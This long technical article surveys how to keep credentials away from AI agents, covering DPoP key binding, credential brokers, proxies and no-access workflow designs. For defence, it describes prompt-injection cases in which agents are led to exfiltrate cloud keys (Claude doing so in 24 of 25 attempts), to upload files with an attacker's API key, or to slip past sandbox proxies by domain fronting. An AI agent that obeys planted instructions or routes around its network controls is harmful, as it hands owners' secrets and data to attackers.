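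Mutual TLS is an older way to bind a token to a key. The client proves it has the private key when it opens the encrypted connection, so it doesn't have to sign each request. This works well inside a single company's network, but less well when a proxy between the agent and the service ends the encrypted connection and opens another, because the service is then connected to the proxy instead of the agent.

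### What a hijacked agent can still do

DPoP does not stop a prompt injection from making the agent misuse its own access. If instructions in a bug report cause the model to request the deletion of a database record, the harness signs a proof for that request as it would for any other. The server deletes the record because the token and signature are valid and the address matches.

Fett and colleagues discuss the same problem in web browsers, where an attacker can sometimes run code inside a legitimate page. That code can use the page's signing key even if it can't copy the key. They write that probably the only feasible defence at this level is to keep the attacker's code out of the page, and they leave the threat out of the standard's scope. An agent's owner is in a harder position, because many agents have to read text from strangers to do their jobs.

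An attacker who briefly controls an agent can also have it sign proofs dated in the future, then use them elsewhere with a copied token. Nonces prevent this because the attacker can't predict them. Even without nonces, each proof used with an access token must contain that token's hash, so it becomes useless when the token expires. The attacker could use a refresh token and a prepared proof to get a new access token, but couldn't use the new token because its hash wasn't available when the agent signed the proofs.

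The attacker gains much more by stealing the private key itself. Artis correctly writes that a stolen JWT is useless without the agent's key, but if the agent keeps both in files, a command that can read the token can usually read the key too. An attacker with both can sign new proofs on any computer, so the key-bound token gives little more protection than a bearer token. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho likewise warn that an attacker who can get a program to run commands may obtain its private keys as well as its tokens.

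### Keeping the private key out of reach

A private key is hardest to steal when the agent can use it without reading it. Some computers have a TPM, a security chip that can create a key and sign with it without exporting it. A secure enclave, an isolated area of a processor, can do the same. Web browsers can create keys that a page can sign with but can't extract. A separate process can also hold the key and sign requests for the agent, provided the agent's commands can't read that process's memory or files.

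Companies already use separate processes for this in service meshes, which manage the connections between programs. Each program has a proxy beside it that holds the private key and authenticates to other proxies, so the program needs no identity credential of its own for these connections. In some meshes, one proxy instead serves every program on a machine, and it must identify each program correctly or one program could act as another.

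| Where the private key is | Attacker who has only a copied token | Attacker who can run commands in the agent runtime |
|---|---|---|
| There is none (bearer token) | Can use the token anywhere until it expires | Can copy the token and use it anywhere until it expires |
| In a file in the agent runtime | Can't use it | Can copy both and use them anywhere until the token expires |
| In hardware or a separate process | Can't use it | Can send requests through the agent, but can't take the key |

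When the key is kept in hardware or a separate process, an attacker has to keep control of the agent to sign new proofs. The owner can end the attack by stopping the agent, unless the attacker has proofs signed in advance, and can find the attacker's requests in the agent's logs. If the attacker copies the key instead, the requests come from another computer and stopping the agent doesn't affect them.

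A security chip signs whatever the software gives it, but a separate process could refuse some requests, such as those to delete bug reports, while signing requests to read them. This limits misuse as well as theft, although narrowing the token's scope would be simpler if the service offers a suitable permission.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends hardware or isolated storage for keys where it is available, but doesn't require it. Many laptops have a security chip, while a small container on a shared cloud machine may have no access to one.

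### Renewals and refresh tokens

An agent that uses five-minute tokens has to renew them 47 times during a four-hour task. Artis's design allows renewal only with the same scope or a narrower one, records every renewal and limits how many an agent can have. The limit is hard to choose because one high enough for the task also lets someone who hijacks the agent at the start keep access for four hours. Hartman's draft instead makes the agent pass attestation again for each new token, but a hijacked agent would pass.

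Short lifetimes also make the agents depend on the token service. The 100 agents in Artis's example would request 72,000 tokens a day if each did 720 tasks. If the service failed for more than five minutes, every agent with a five-minute token would have to stop. Longer-lived tokens would keep them working through a brief failure, but would also give a thief more time to use a stolen token.

Workload identity can prove which program is running, but an agent also needs permission to use each person's data. A company's email assistant, for example, needs each employee's permission to read her mailbox. With OAuth, the employee approves this access once in her browser, and the assistant may then store a refresh token. If the token lasts for months, it becomes a new long-lived secret.

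An authorization server can make a stolen refresh token harder to use. Under DPoP, it binds the refresh token to the agent's key if the agent is a public client, meaning an application with no credential of its own. Other applications have to authenticate whenever they use a refresh token. Kasselman and colleagues say these applications should authenticate with short-lived workload credentials instead of a stored client secret. A thief would then need both the refresh token and the agent's identity. Someone who can run commands in the agent runtime may be able to get both.

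### How quickly a token can be cancelled

Revoking a token often takes effect late or never, because a service can check a JWT's signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer. This check is fast and works even when the issuer is offline, but it doesn't show whether the issuer has revoked the token. In Kubernetes, an owner can tie a token to a particular program instance so that deleting the instance revokes the token. According to Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho, a service detects this only if it asks Kubernetes to review the token, so a service that checks only the signature keeps accepting it.

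Checking every token with the issuer solves this, but it adds a network call and makes the service depend on the issuer. Services can also subscribe to notifications. Kasselman and colleagues suggest the Shared Signals Framework, a standard that lets an issuer announce that it has ended a session or that a token may have been stolen. Services that receive the announcement should discard their stored tokens and stop relying on earlier access decisions. The draft makes subscribing optional, so an owner has to find out which of her services subscribe.

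Artis says revocation in his design reaches every service in under 30 seconds, but he gives no measurements. If the tokens last five minutes, this saves at most four and a half minutes over letting them expire. Fast revocation would matter far more for the 365-day Kubernetes token. Palo Alto Networks calls an agent's identity a "kill switch", which is accurate only if revoking that identity soon cuts off access to the services the agent uses.

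### Standards for agent identity

The techniques are further along than the guidance on using them for agents. DPoP has been a proposed internet standard since September 2023, and cloud providers have offered workload identity for years. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, has a working group on workload identity, WIMSE. In April 2026, IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* listed seven active drafts from the group, including an architecture and formats for credentials and proofs. It also listed related proposals on AI agents that the group had not adopted.

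Kasselman and colleagues, who work for companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, published the latest version of their own proposal in July. They treat an agent as a kind of workload and apply existing standards to it instead of defining a new protocol. By 9 September the WIMSE group had adopted the proposal, which now continues under the group's name. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which isn't yet a standard and may change.

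The draft requires that the language model have no access to the agent's own credentials or to those the agent needs for tools and services. Keeping tokens out of the prompt isn't enough if the agent has a shell, because the model's commands may still reach the harness's files or memory, or the metadata endpoint.

The draft also says that clicking "approve" in an agent's own interface doesn't count as authorization. The agent has to turn the approval into a grant from the authorization server, which could send a request to the user's phone. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could use its control of the interface to report an approval the user never gave.

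The draft recommends transaction tokens for services built from many smaller programs. A payment service could exchange the agent's access token for one that covers a single payment of a fixed amount, and pass only that token between its internal programs. Someone who found the transaction token in a log couldn't use it to pay a larger sum. But the token would still authorize the wrong payment if a prompt injection had made the agent request it.

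The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They ask how organizations should identify and control agents that act with little human supervision (Biometric Update, *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*), and they outline a possible project to demonstrate solutions. NIST accepted comments until 2 April (ExecutiveGov, *NIST Releases Concept Paper on AI Agent Identity, Authorization Controls*). The paper received more than 600 formal responses. Galluzzo (2026) still calls the project "planned" in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a conference session scheduled for 10 November.

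### Services that issue only static keys

Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys "an antipattern for agent identity", partly because they don't identify the caller. Agent owners can't avoid these keys on their own, because each service's operator decides which credentials it accepts. Astrix's survey found far more MCP servers using static credentials than OAuth.

An agent that needs a static key can use workload identity to prove who it is to a secrets manager and receive the key when it starts, so the owner doesn't have to store a password for the secrets manager. As with Astrix's tool, though, the key is then in the agent runtime and keeps working after the agent stops. Hartman's draft allows a broker to give the agent such a key and revoke it after the task, but only as a last resort, because the key remains valid if the revocation fails. To keep a static key out of the runtime,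 the owner needs a broker that attaches the key to the agent's requests.

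## Brokers that attach the credential outside the agent

A credential broker runs outside the agent runtime and attaches the real key to the agent's requests. The service receives an ordinary request with a valid key, so its operator doesn't have to support short-lived tokens or key binding.

Anthropic's hosted agent service first kept the harness, the credentials and the code Claude wrote in one container, according to the company's *Scaling Managed Agents*. To get the tokens, a prompt injection only had to make Claude read its own environment, and an attacker could then use them to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered narrowing the tokens' scope, but that meant guessing what an increasingly capable model couldn't do with a limited token. It instead kept the tokens where the sandbox couldn't reach them.

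### One request through a broker

Suppose the developer gives her GitHub token to a broker and runs her agent in a sandbox. When the agent lists the open bugs, the request goes through six steps:

1. The agent's command-line tool reads an environment variable, as before, but the variable contains only a placeholder, a string that GitHub would reject. The tool puts the placeholder in the Authorization header.
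2. The network takes the request to the broker. A firewall outside the sandbox blocks every other route.
3. The broker identifies the agent by a session token, a certificate or the connection on which the request arrived.
4. The broker checks the host, method and path against the rules for this agent. The rules might allow it to read the issues of one repository at api.github.com and nothing else.
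5. The broker replaces the placeholder with the real token and sends the request to GitHub over an encrypted connection.
6. GitHub returns the list of bugs. The broker removes any secrets it recognizes and passes the rest to the agent.

The agent now has only the placeholder to copy, so a copy in the context, a log or a published script doesn't give a stranger access to GitHub. Rotation is also simpler, because the developer replaces the token in the broker and the agent keeps running with the same placeholder.

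Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained*, a vendor's article, lists brokers of this kind from Anthropic, Vercel, Cloudflare and LangChain. Docker's sandboxes use a similar proxy, which replaces a placeholder with the real credential only in requests to hosts the owner has configured. For programs that check the format of their key when they start, Docker's *Credentials* describes an experimental setting that lets the owner choose a placeholder in the expected format.

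These products don't all check the path. *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes how the owner registers an API key with Anthropic, along with the name of an environment variable and the domains the key may reach. The list can include up to 16 hosts, but no paths or ports. With this setting alone, the proxy would attach the developer's token to a request to delete a branch as well as to a request for the list of bugs, so she would still have to narrow the token's scope at GitHub.

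### Encrypted traffic

A program normally encrypts its request all the way to the service, so a proxy in between can read little more than the host name. The proxy can block the connection, but it can't read the path or change a header. A broker can attach a key only if the program's encrypted connection ends at the broker instead of the service.

The broker creates a certificate for api.github.com and signs it with its own certificate authority, which the owner has configured the sandbox to trust. The agent's tool then accepts the broker as GitHub. The broker decrypts the request, checks it, attaches the token and opens a second encrypted connection to the real GitHub. It must check GitHub's certificate on that connection, like any other client.

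Some tools reject the broker's certificate because they come with their own list of trusted authorities. Claude Code trusts both its own list and the operating system's, according to Anthropic, so installing the broker's authority there is enough. Other tools need separate configuration, and a program that accepts only one specific certificate can't connect this way. The authority's private key is also a new secret that has to stay in the broker, because anyone who has it and can intercept the sandbox's traffic can impersonate any website to the agent.

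The owner can avoid the impersonation by having the agent call the broker at the broker's own address. Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to an LLM gateway* describes this for model requests, with the developer entering the gateway's address in the settings. This approach works only for tools that allow the address they call to be changed.

A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic is also easier to bypass. Anthropic warns that its sandbox proxy, by default, allows or blocks each connection based on the host name that the program supplies. Code in the sandbox can name a permitted host in the visible part of the connection and a different one inside the encrypted request. If the same content delivery network serves both hosts, it may pass the request to the second host. A broker that decrypts the request can prevent this technique, called domain fronting, by comparing the two names.

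Some services require the broker to do more than replace a placeholder. Amazon's cloud services usually expect the caller to sign each request with a secret key that never appears in the request, so the broker has to calculate the signature. For Git, Anthropic's hosted service uses the repository's token to copy the repository when it sets up the sandbox, then configures Git so that the agent can send and fetch changes without handling the token. An ordinary Git installation may save such a token in a configuration file that any command can read, and Anthropic doesn't explain how its version avoids this.

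### Tool gateways and network proxies

A broker can offer the agent a fixed list of tools, such as one that lists issues and one that adds a comment, instead of passing on web requests. The agent supplies the tool's name and arguments, and the broker builds the request. In Anthropic's hosted service, a proxy for MCP tools receives a token associated with the session, fetches the matching credential from a vault and calls the outside service.

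A tool gateway can enforce limits that the service doesn't offer. The developer couldn't get a GitHub token that allows only comments, but her gateway could include a comment tool and no tool for closing issues. The agent also can't choose where the key goes, because the gateway fills in the address.

A general network proxy lets the agent use command-line tools and scripts it has just written, without anyone building a gateway tool for each action. But the owner has to write rules based on hosts, methods and paths, which may not show what a request does. For example, GitHub's GraphQL API receives both reads and changes as POST requests to a single address, so the broker would have to interpret the body of each request to tell them apart. The owner could instead block that address and allow only GitHub's REST API, where the method and path usually distinguish reading from deleting.

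An owner can use a tool gateway for sensitive services and a network proxy for the rest. The gateway's limits hold only if the proxy doesn't attach a key for those same sensitive services.

### The Credential Broker for Agents draft

Hartman published the most detailed public design, CB4A, as an individual IETF draft on 29 March 2026. No working group had adopted it. The draft was due to expire on 30 September, and no second version had appeared by late August. A separate document, *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026), proposes a related protocol.

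CB4A divides the broker into two components. The policy decision point decides whether an agent may have access and never handles a credential. The credential delivery point can read the vault, but it acts only on a signed decision from the policy decision point.

An agent asks for access by submitting a signed form with its identity, the service, the action, the scope, a reason and a duration. In the draft's example, an agent asks for 60 seconds of access to post a weekly summary in a Slack channel. The decision point must ignore the reason, because a hijacked agent could write a persuasive one, but it keeps the text for later investigations. It compares the request with the company's policy and the agent's past behaviour. Low-risk requests get immediate approval. Riskier ones go to a person's device, and the broker refuses them if nobody answers within five minutes. For destructive requests,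 the approver must log in with a security key or an equally strong method.

Hartman writes that breaking into one component doesn't give an attacker the other. This is true of the stored keys, since the decision point has none. But an attacker who controls both the decision point and an agent can sign approvals, and the delivery point will issue that agent any token they name. An attacker in the delivery point can copy the real keys as the delivery point uses them, which Hartman rates as a critical threat.

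The draft describes three ways for the broker to give the agent access:

| Model | What the agent receives | Who calls the service | Effect on speed | Hartman's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | The service's reply, and no credential for the service | The broker | An extra network hop for every call | Fallback |
| Minted token | A token that expires within seconds or minutes | The agent | One extra request for each token | First choice |
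| Wrapped key | The real long-lived key, until the broker revokes it | The agent | None, according to the draft | Last resort |

Only the proxy is a zero-credential design, because the other two models put something the service accepts into the agent runtime. The wrapped key is usable only where the broker can revoke the key automatically and get another for the next task, although Hartman writes that it works with any interface. If two agents share the key, revoking it after one agent's task cuts off the other.

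### Proxy or minted token?

Hartman prefers minted tokens for speed and scale. The agent calls the service directly, so the broker handles one request per token instead of every request and reply. A proxy can become a bottleneck, has to handle each service's request format, and stops every agent's calls when it fails. With minted tokens, agents can keep working during a broker outage until their tokens expire.

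Posta, in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, argues that most companies should instead make the proxy their first choice. He helps build agentgateway, an open-source gateway with a commercial version, so he has an interest in the answer. His main objection is that a minted token is still a reusable secret inside the agent. Key binding would solve this if services checked it, but he says they don't for GitHub's personal tokens, API keys and most OAuth tokens for business software.

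He also points out that a broker often can't create the token it needs. GitHub won't exchange a company's login token for a token that acts as one of its employees. The employee has to approve the access in her browser, and something has to store the resulting token. The short-lived GitHub tokens Hartman lists are installation tokens, which act as an application and which GitHub can issue without asking an employee each time.

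In practice, the two positions overlap. Hartman's security rules require a broker to bind tokens to a key. If a service doesn't support key binding, his design sends the agent's calls through a proxy, which checks the agent's signature before attaching the real credential. If Posta is right that few services support key binding, a company following those rules would use the proxy for most services. But the draft leaves both key binding and the proxy out of its smallest version, where the agent gets a minted bearer token.

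Agentgateway handles employee approval by letting the agent's first call fail. The gateway returns an error with a web address where the employee can approve the access. Once she does, the gateway stores the access and refresh tokens under her identity and attaches her token when the agent repeats the call. The gateway has to check that the person who approves the access is the one whose agent asked for it. Otherwise an attacker could send his own link to a colleague, and the gateway would store her GitHub token under his identity.

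A newer standard, ID-JAG, lets a company's administrator approve such access centrally, so employees don't have to approve it individually. Posta notes that both the company's login system and the outside service must support ID-JAG, and that the gateway would still have to store the resulting token between calls.

The argument about speed lacks measurements. Hartman calls the proxy's delay "high" and gives a number only for automatic approvals, which should take under 10 milliseconds. Posta gives no timings. If a proxy added 20 milliseconds to each call, an agent that makes 200 calls would finish four seconds later, which hardly matters if the model takes seconds to choose each action. The proxy would slow an agent more if it copies terabytes between storage accounts, because all the data has to pass through the proxy.

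The proxy is the better choice for an agent that makes small requests with a long-lived key. Minted tokens make more sense for bulk transfers if the service can limit each token to one folder and a few minutes.

### Sixteen probes of a working broker

Kenney and colleagues tested whether a broker keeps keys away from an agent's code. They ran two experiments on 27 September 2026 in the sandbox of Corvic Security Vault, their employer's product. Code in this sandbox names a connector, and the vault attaches that connector's key to requests for its host. Each connector is a stored record that pairs a key with one service's host. One experiment used a connector for FRED, an economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and the other a connector for GitHub.

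The researchers set the expected result of each probe in advance. As a positive control, they sent GitHub a request that had to succeed, and GitHub returned an authenticated identity even though the code supplied no token. Without this control, a sandbox with no network connection could have passed the leak tests.

As negative controls, the researchers sent requests to which the vault should not attach a key. Echo services, which return whatever they receive, sent back no Authorization header or recognizable token. OpenAI's API rejected the requests as unauthenticated in both experiments.

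They then searched the sandbox for secrets. None of its 20 environment variables had a suspicious name or value. The code could read `/proc/self/environ`, the file that exposed the key in Microsoft's attack on Claude Code, but found no recognizable secret there. Twelve common credential files were absent, and requests to Amazon's and Google's metadata endpoints timed out after six seconds. All 16 probes gave the expected result.

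The FRED connector exposed no key, but it didn't work. FRED requires the key as a URL parameter, and the connector was configured to send it in the Authorization header, so FRED returned a missing-key error. The researchers scored this failure separately from the 16 security results and concluded that storing keys centrally doesn't ensure that each connector is configured correctly.

The failure also weakens the other FRED results. No FRED request succeeded, so the vault may never have attached a key, and in that case the key couldn't have reached an echo service. Only the GitHub experiment included both a successful authenticated call and the checks for leaks.

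The study is small, and the researchers tested their own company's product. They looked for secrets by matching known formats and suspicious names, so they could have missed an unusual key. They also didn't test redirects, DNS rebinding or a hostile service at a permitted address. These cases are harder for a broker because a request can pass the host check and still end up somewhere else.

### Routes around the broker

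A broker protects only the keys that the owner has moved into it. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine instructions. One step in the prompt was to read the file where Amazon's tools store cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude did this in 24 of 25 attempts. A broker holding a GitHub token would not have protected the Amazon keys in that file. The company concludes that only blocking the file and the outside address would have stopped the attack, since the instructions came from the user and looked legitimate.

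The network also has to force the agent's traffic through the broker. Many programs read their proxy settings from environment variables, and code in the sandbox can change or ignore them. Hartman recommends firewall rules, or software that intercepts outgoing traffic. He also suggests DNS settings that point a service's name to the broker, but these are weak on their own because code can connect directly to an IP address.

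If the agent reaches GitHub directly without a key, GitHub rejects any request that needs one. A direct route is more dangerous when an attacker supplies their own key. Someone reported such an attack on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, which runs code in a virtual machine and could contact only domains approved by a proxy. The attacker puts a file containing hidden instructions and their own Anthropic API key in the user's folder. Claude follows the instructions, reads other files in the folder and uses the key to upload them to the attacker's account on Anthropic's file service. The proxy allows the upload because api.anthropic.com is an approved domain.

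This attack did not require stealing any of the user's keys. Anthropic fixed the flaw with a proxy that decrypts traffic to its interface and accepts only requests with the VM's own session token. A broker should likewise remove or reject any credential the agent supplies, instead of adding the real key only when the header is empty. Anthropic notes that its established isolation software had been dependable, but the proxy it had written itself had failed.

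A broker can also leak the key if its settings are too loose. Pluto Security's *Securing Claude Managed Agents* found that the network controls in Anthropic's hosted service held up in its tests, but that the default setting allows full outbound internet access. The owner can also leave a stored key unrestricted, in which case, according to Anthropic, the proxy substitutes the key in requests to any host that the network settings permit. If an owner left both settings open, the proxy, like SlotGuard, could put the real key into a request to an attacker's server.

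### Redirects, DNS and replies

A service can answer a request with a redirect, which tells the client to try another address. If the broker follows the redirect and keeps the Authorization header, it sends the key to a host its rules may not allow. Many HTTP libraries remove this header when the host changes, but they may leave a key in a header with a custom name. Returning the redirect to the agent is safer, because the agent then has to send a new request, which the broker checks like any other.

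In DNS rebinding, the owner of a domain changes its IP address after a program has checked it. An attacker who controls a permitted domain could first point it at an ordinary server, then at an address inside the broker's network. The broker may be able to reach a metadata endpoint that the sandbox can't, and it would return the response to the agent. To prevent this, the broker should look up the address once, refuse internal addresses and connect to the address it checked. Rebinding is less useful for stealing the developer's GitHub token, because the attacker doesn't control GitHub's domain and can't present a valid certificate for it.

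Replies can contain secrets even when the request goes to the right place, because some services normally issue or list credentials. Storm-3168 got its storage keys this way. If an agent makes the same request through a broker and the broker forwards the reply, the agent gets a new key that works elsewhere. The owner can block requests that create or list credentials, which is more reliable than trying to recognize every kind of key in a reply.

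A filter is still useful for catching a key that the broker attached, for example if a faulty service repeats the request's headers in an error message. For other secrets, it has the same limits as any redaction program. Download links are another gap because some contain a working token, as did the link that exposed 38 terabytes of Microsoft's data.

The broker's own logs need the same care. If the FRED connector worked correctly, the broker would add the key to the web address, so a log of complete addresses would contain the key. Kenney and colleagues recommend removing authorization headers from these logs, along with secrets in web addresses, including download links.

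### The agent's token and the broker's machine

The agent needs a credential for the broker itself, unless the broker recognizes the agent by its connection. With agentgateway, this credential is a token from the company's login system. If the broker holds keys to ten services for that agent, a thief who steals the token can access all ten, but can't copy the keys and has to stay within the broker's rules.

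The owner can limit this by accepting connections only from the sandbox's network and binding the token to a private key. A token that lasts only one session also helps. Claude Cowork gives each VM a token with reduced access for the session, and Anthropic can revoke it without ending the user's login. A broker that identifies the sandbox by its connection leaves no token to steal, but it treats every program in the sandbox as the agent.

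The broker also has to be isolated from the agent. If it runs under the same user account as the agent's commands, those commands can often read its files and environment variables. Hartman includes a similar case in his list of threats, in which an agent reads credentials from another program's files or memory on the same machine. This seems to conflict with his claim that a home installation, with all the components on one computer, has the same trust model as a large company's.

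ZenML's *Credential Proxy* gives a small example with better separation, running the sandbox and the proxy in different containers. The reader can list each container's environment variables to confirm that only the proxy has the token. This check uses ordinary Docker commands, so an agent allowed to run Docker commands on that machine could read the proxy's variables the same way.

Sandboxed processes on one machine share an operating-system kernel, and Anthropic warns that a kernel flaw could let code escape. Cowork runs in a VM, which has its own kernel and so provides stronger isolation. The user's credentials stay in the host computer's keychain, outside the VM. But the proxy that now blocks attackers' API keys runs inside the VM, because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other clients. Code that gained full control of the VM might be able to disable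 the proxy, though it still couldn't read the keychain.

### LiteLLM and the risk of keeping keys together

A broker gives attackers one place to find many keys. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that passes requests to model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, holds its users' keys for all of these providers. Hartman uses its compromise in March 2026 as the main example of why agents need a broker, although LiteLLM is itself a kind of broker for model keys.

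According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), two malicious versions of its package were available on the Python Package Index for about 40 minutes on 24 March. They searched for SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens, database passwords and environment variables, and sent what they found to a domain that imitated LiteLLM's. The company advised anyone who had installed either version to replace every secret on the machine.

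The attack probably began with Trivy, the security scanner whose first credential rotation had failed. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, say they believe a compromised copy of Trivy ran in the company's build system. The system did not pin Trivy to a specific version, and it kept long-lived publishing keys in environment variables that every build step could read. LiteLLM has since started separating the build steps and moving to short-lived publishing credentials.

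The size of the theft is uncertain. Hartman's draft gives more than 300 gigabytes of compressed credentials and about 500,000 corporate identities for the whole campaign, which also affected other software. LiteLLM's notice gives no totals. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that the security company Hudson Rock found a 153-gigabyte archive with 433,909 files, linked to 2,488 business domains. Another company, CloudSEK, estimated that the attack may have exposed more than 2,500 organizations and 434,000 build pipelines. The pipeline estimate is so close to Hudson Rock's file count that CloudSEK may have counted files instead of separate pipelines. The article also cites a claim of 195 terabytes, more than a thousand times the size of Hudson Rock's archive. None of these figures confirms the 500,000 identities in Hartman's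 draft.

The March attack is also weaker evidence about brokers than Hartman suggests. Customers who ran the gateway from LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe, because the image pinned its dependencies to specific versions. The malicious package could steal secrets from any computer that installed it, including build machines that used LiteLLM as an ordinary library. Hudson Rock's archive included 118,829 sets of data from such build machines. Many of the losses may therefore have come from keys scattered across build systems, and a broker could have reduced the number of those keys.

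A flaw disclosed in April shows more directly the danger of keeping many credentials in one place. When LiteLLM's gateway checked a caller's key, it put the supplied text straight into a database query. A stranger could write database commands in the Authorization header, and the gateway would run them before identifying the caller. SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* reports that attackers used the flaw to access tables with sensitive information. ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the attempts began about 36 hours after the flaw appeared in a public advisory database and targeted the tables that held model providers' credentials and the gateway's own keys.

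SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug* quotes a warning that such a gateway also holds the prompts and the model's answers. An attacker who controls the gateway may be able to read the company's conversations and take its keys.

Posta acknowledges the same problem in agentgateway, whose database holds each user's tokens for outside services. The commercial version encrypts the tokens and keeps the master key in a separate key-management service, and another component must approve each decryption. An attacker who copied only the database, as LiteLLM's flaw allowed, couldn't read the tokens. An attacker who controlled the running gateway could still have tokens decrypted one at a time, or use them as the gateway attached them to requests.

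Owners can limit that damage by running separate brokers for different teams or services, so one compromise doesn't expose every key. Hartman also recommends storing a few decoy credentials that no agent should request. An attempt to use one is a strong sign that someone has broken into the broker or copied its contents, so the owner can start revoking the real keys before the thief has tried them all.

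## Agents that work without authenticated access

The developer's agent can summarize her open bugs without a key or a broker. An ordinary script can download the bugs to a file before the agent starts, and the agent can work from the file. Someone who hijacks this agent gains no access to GitHub through it. The script still needs a key, but in a no-access design only ordinary code or a person handles the credential, and no language model decides what to do with it.

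### Fetching the data beforehand

GitHub's *DeterministicOps*, a guide to combining scripts with agents, describes an agent that writes release notes. Each time a developer releases a new version, a script uses a GitHub token to fetch the release details and up to 100 merged pull requests (code changes that the project has accepted), then saves them in two files. The agent reads the files, sorts the changes into categories and writes the notes.

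A prompt injection in a pull request can't change what the script fetches, because the model starts only after the script has finished. The script can also restrict the data more precisely than a token's scope can. In GitHub's example, it saves only the number, title and labels of each pull request, so instructions hidden in a description or comment never reach the agent, and an attacker would have to fit them into the title.

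According to GitHub's *Custom Steps and Jobs*, these scripts run outside the agent's sandbox, with only the ordinary protections of GitHub's automation service. If a script saves the token along with the data, the agent may find the token.

The copy starts to go out of date as soon as the script makes it. GitHub's guide makes this much worse with an example that reuses an earlier download to save time. The step is named "Check cache and fetch only new data", but the script skips the download whenever it finds a saved list, and every run restores the latest one. After the first run, the agent would keep getting the same pull requests until the cache disappeared. An owner who copies the example should make the script download a new list once the saved one reaches a certain age.

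### Removing secrets after set-up

Coding agents often need a secret only once, to download a private library. Codex cloud, the version of OpenAI's coding agent that runs in containers managed by the company, handles such downloads before the agent starts. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a set-up script, which has network access and can use the owner's secrets, first installs whatever the project needs. OpenAI then removes the secrets and starts the agent, which has no internet access by default. The agent can therefore use the library without having the token that fetched it.

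The owner has to enter the token as a secret, not as an environment variable, to keep it from the agent. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, only secrets are removed before the agent starts, while environment variables remain for the whole task.

Removing a secret may not remove copies that the set-up script made. In *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user describes a script that writes a GitHub token into Git's configuration to download private code. Git saves this setting in a file, so the token would probably still be there when the agent started, unless the script deleted the setting first. Without internet access, the agent couldn't send the token directly to an attacker, but it could include the token in the code it produces.

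Some programs need secrets while they run. A user in another forum thread, *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, had Python code that called several language models and needed their API keys for as long as the container was running. Entering the keys as environment variables would make them available to the code, but it would also let the agent read them. OpenAI recommends that developers who build their own agents use a broker for other companies' keys. Even then, the agent's code can read one OpenAI key, which can only be used to connect an environment to the service.

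### Proposing a change for another job to make

An agent that comments on bugs also has to get its comments to GitHub. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the agent writes down its proposed changes, and a separate job makes them after the agent has stopped. Microsoft recommended this design in its June report on the Claude Code Action flaw. GitHub (2026) released Agentic Workflows as a public preview on 11 June, and Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, reports that GitHub opened it to every repository on its site on 28 October.

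The owner writes the agent's instructions in plain language and adds settings for permissions and permitted outputs. A compiler turns these into an ordinary workflow for GitHub's automation service. If the developer wants a comment on every new bug report, the workflow runs like this:

1. Agent job: the agent runs in a container with read-only permissions. It reads the bug report and the code through a tool server in another container.
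2. Proposal: to post a comment, the agent calls a tool that checks the format of the request and adds it to a file as one line of JSON, a standard text format for data. The tool reports success, although nothing has changed on GitHub.
3. Handover: when the agent finishes, the job uploads the file to GitHub's storage. If the agent has changed any code, the job also uploads a patch, which lists the changed lines.
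4. Threat check: a second AI agent, in a job without write permission, looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of policy. If it finds any, the workflow stops.
5. Change: another job downloads the file, runs its own checks and posts the comment. This job has permission to write.

A line in the file might be `{"type": "add_comment", "body": "This looks like a duplicate of bug 41."}`. The final job can inspect such a line before it does anything. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft from October, sets out the order of the checks:

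| Check | If a proposal fails |
|---|---|
| It has the right fields for its type | The job rejects it |
| The number of proposals of this type is within the owner's limit | The job rejects the whole batch |
| Its text contains nothing unsafe | The job removes the unsafe part, or rejects the proposal if it can't |
| Its links go to permitted sites, if the owner has listed any | The job removes the links |
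| Its target repository is on the owner's list | The job rejects it |
| Any item it refers to exists | The job rejects it |

An owner who makes no list of repositories limits the agent to the one where the workflow runs.

The job calls GitHub only after that. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the job needs write permission for issues to post a comment, and for both code and pull requests to propose a code change. The job's token could therefore also close issues, but a hijacked agent can't use it to do so unless the developer has listed closing issues as a permitted output.

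### The credentials that remain

In GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the company writes that it wanted agents to have "zero access to secrets". The workflow around the agent still uses several:

| Credential | Where it is | What a hijacked agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Key for the model provider | A proxy in a separate container | Send requests to the model |
| Read-only GitHub token | The GitHub tool server's container | Read whatever the token covers |
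| Keys for other tools | A gateway in a separate container | Use the tools the owner has allowed |
| GitHub token with write permission | The job that runs after the agent | Submit proposals |

The model key is typically an API key from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Owners who use Claude or Gemini can replace it with workload identity, according to GitHub, and those who use GitHub's own Copilot can have model requests billed through the workflow's built-in token. In Microsoft's attack, Claude Code found the key in its own process. The agent here can't do that because the key is in another container. But GitHub warns that the proxy does not protect against code already running in the agent's container. An attacker who runs code there could probably use the proxy to run up the owner's bill.

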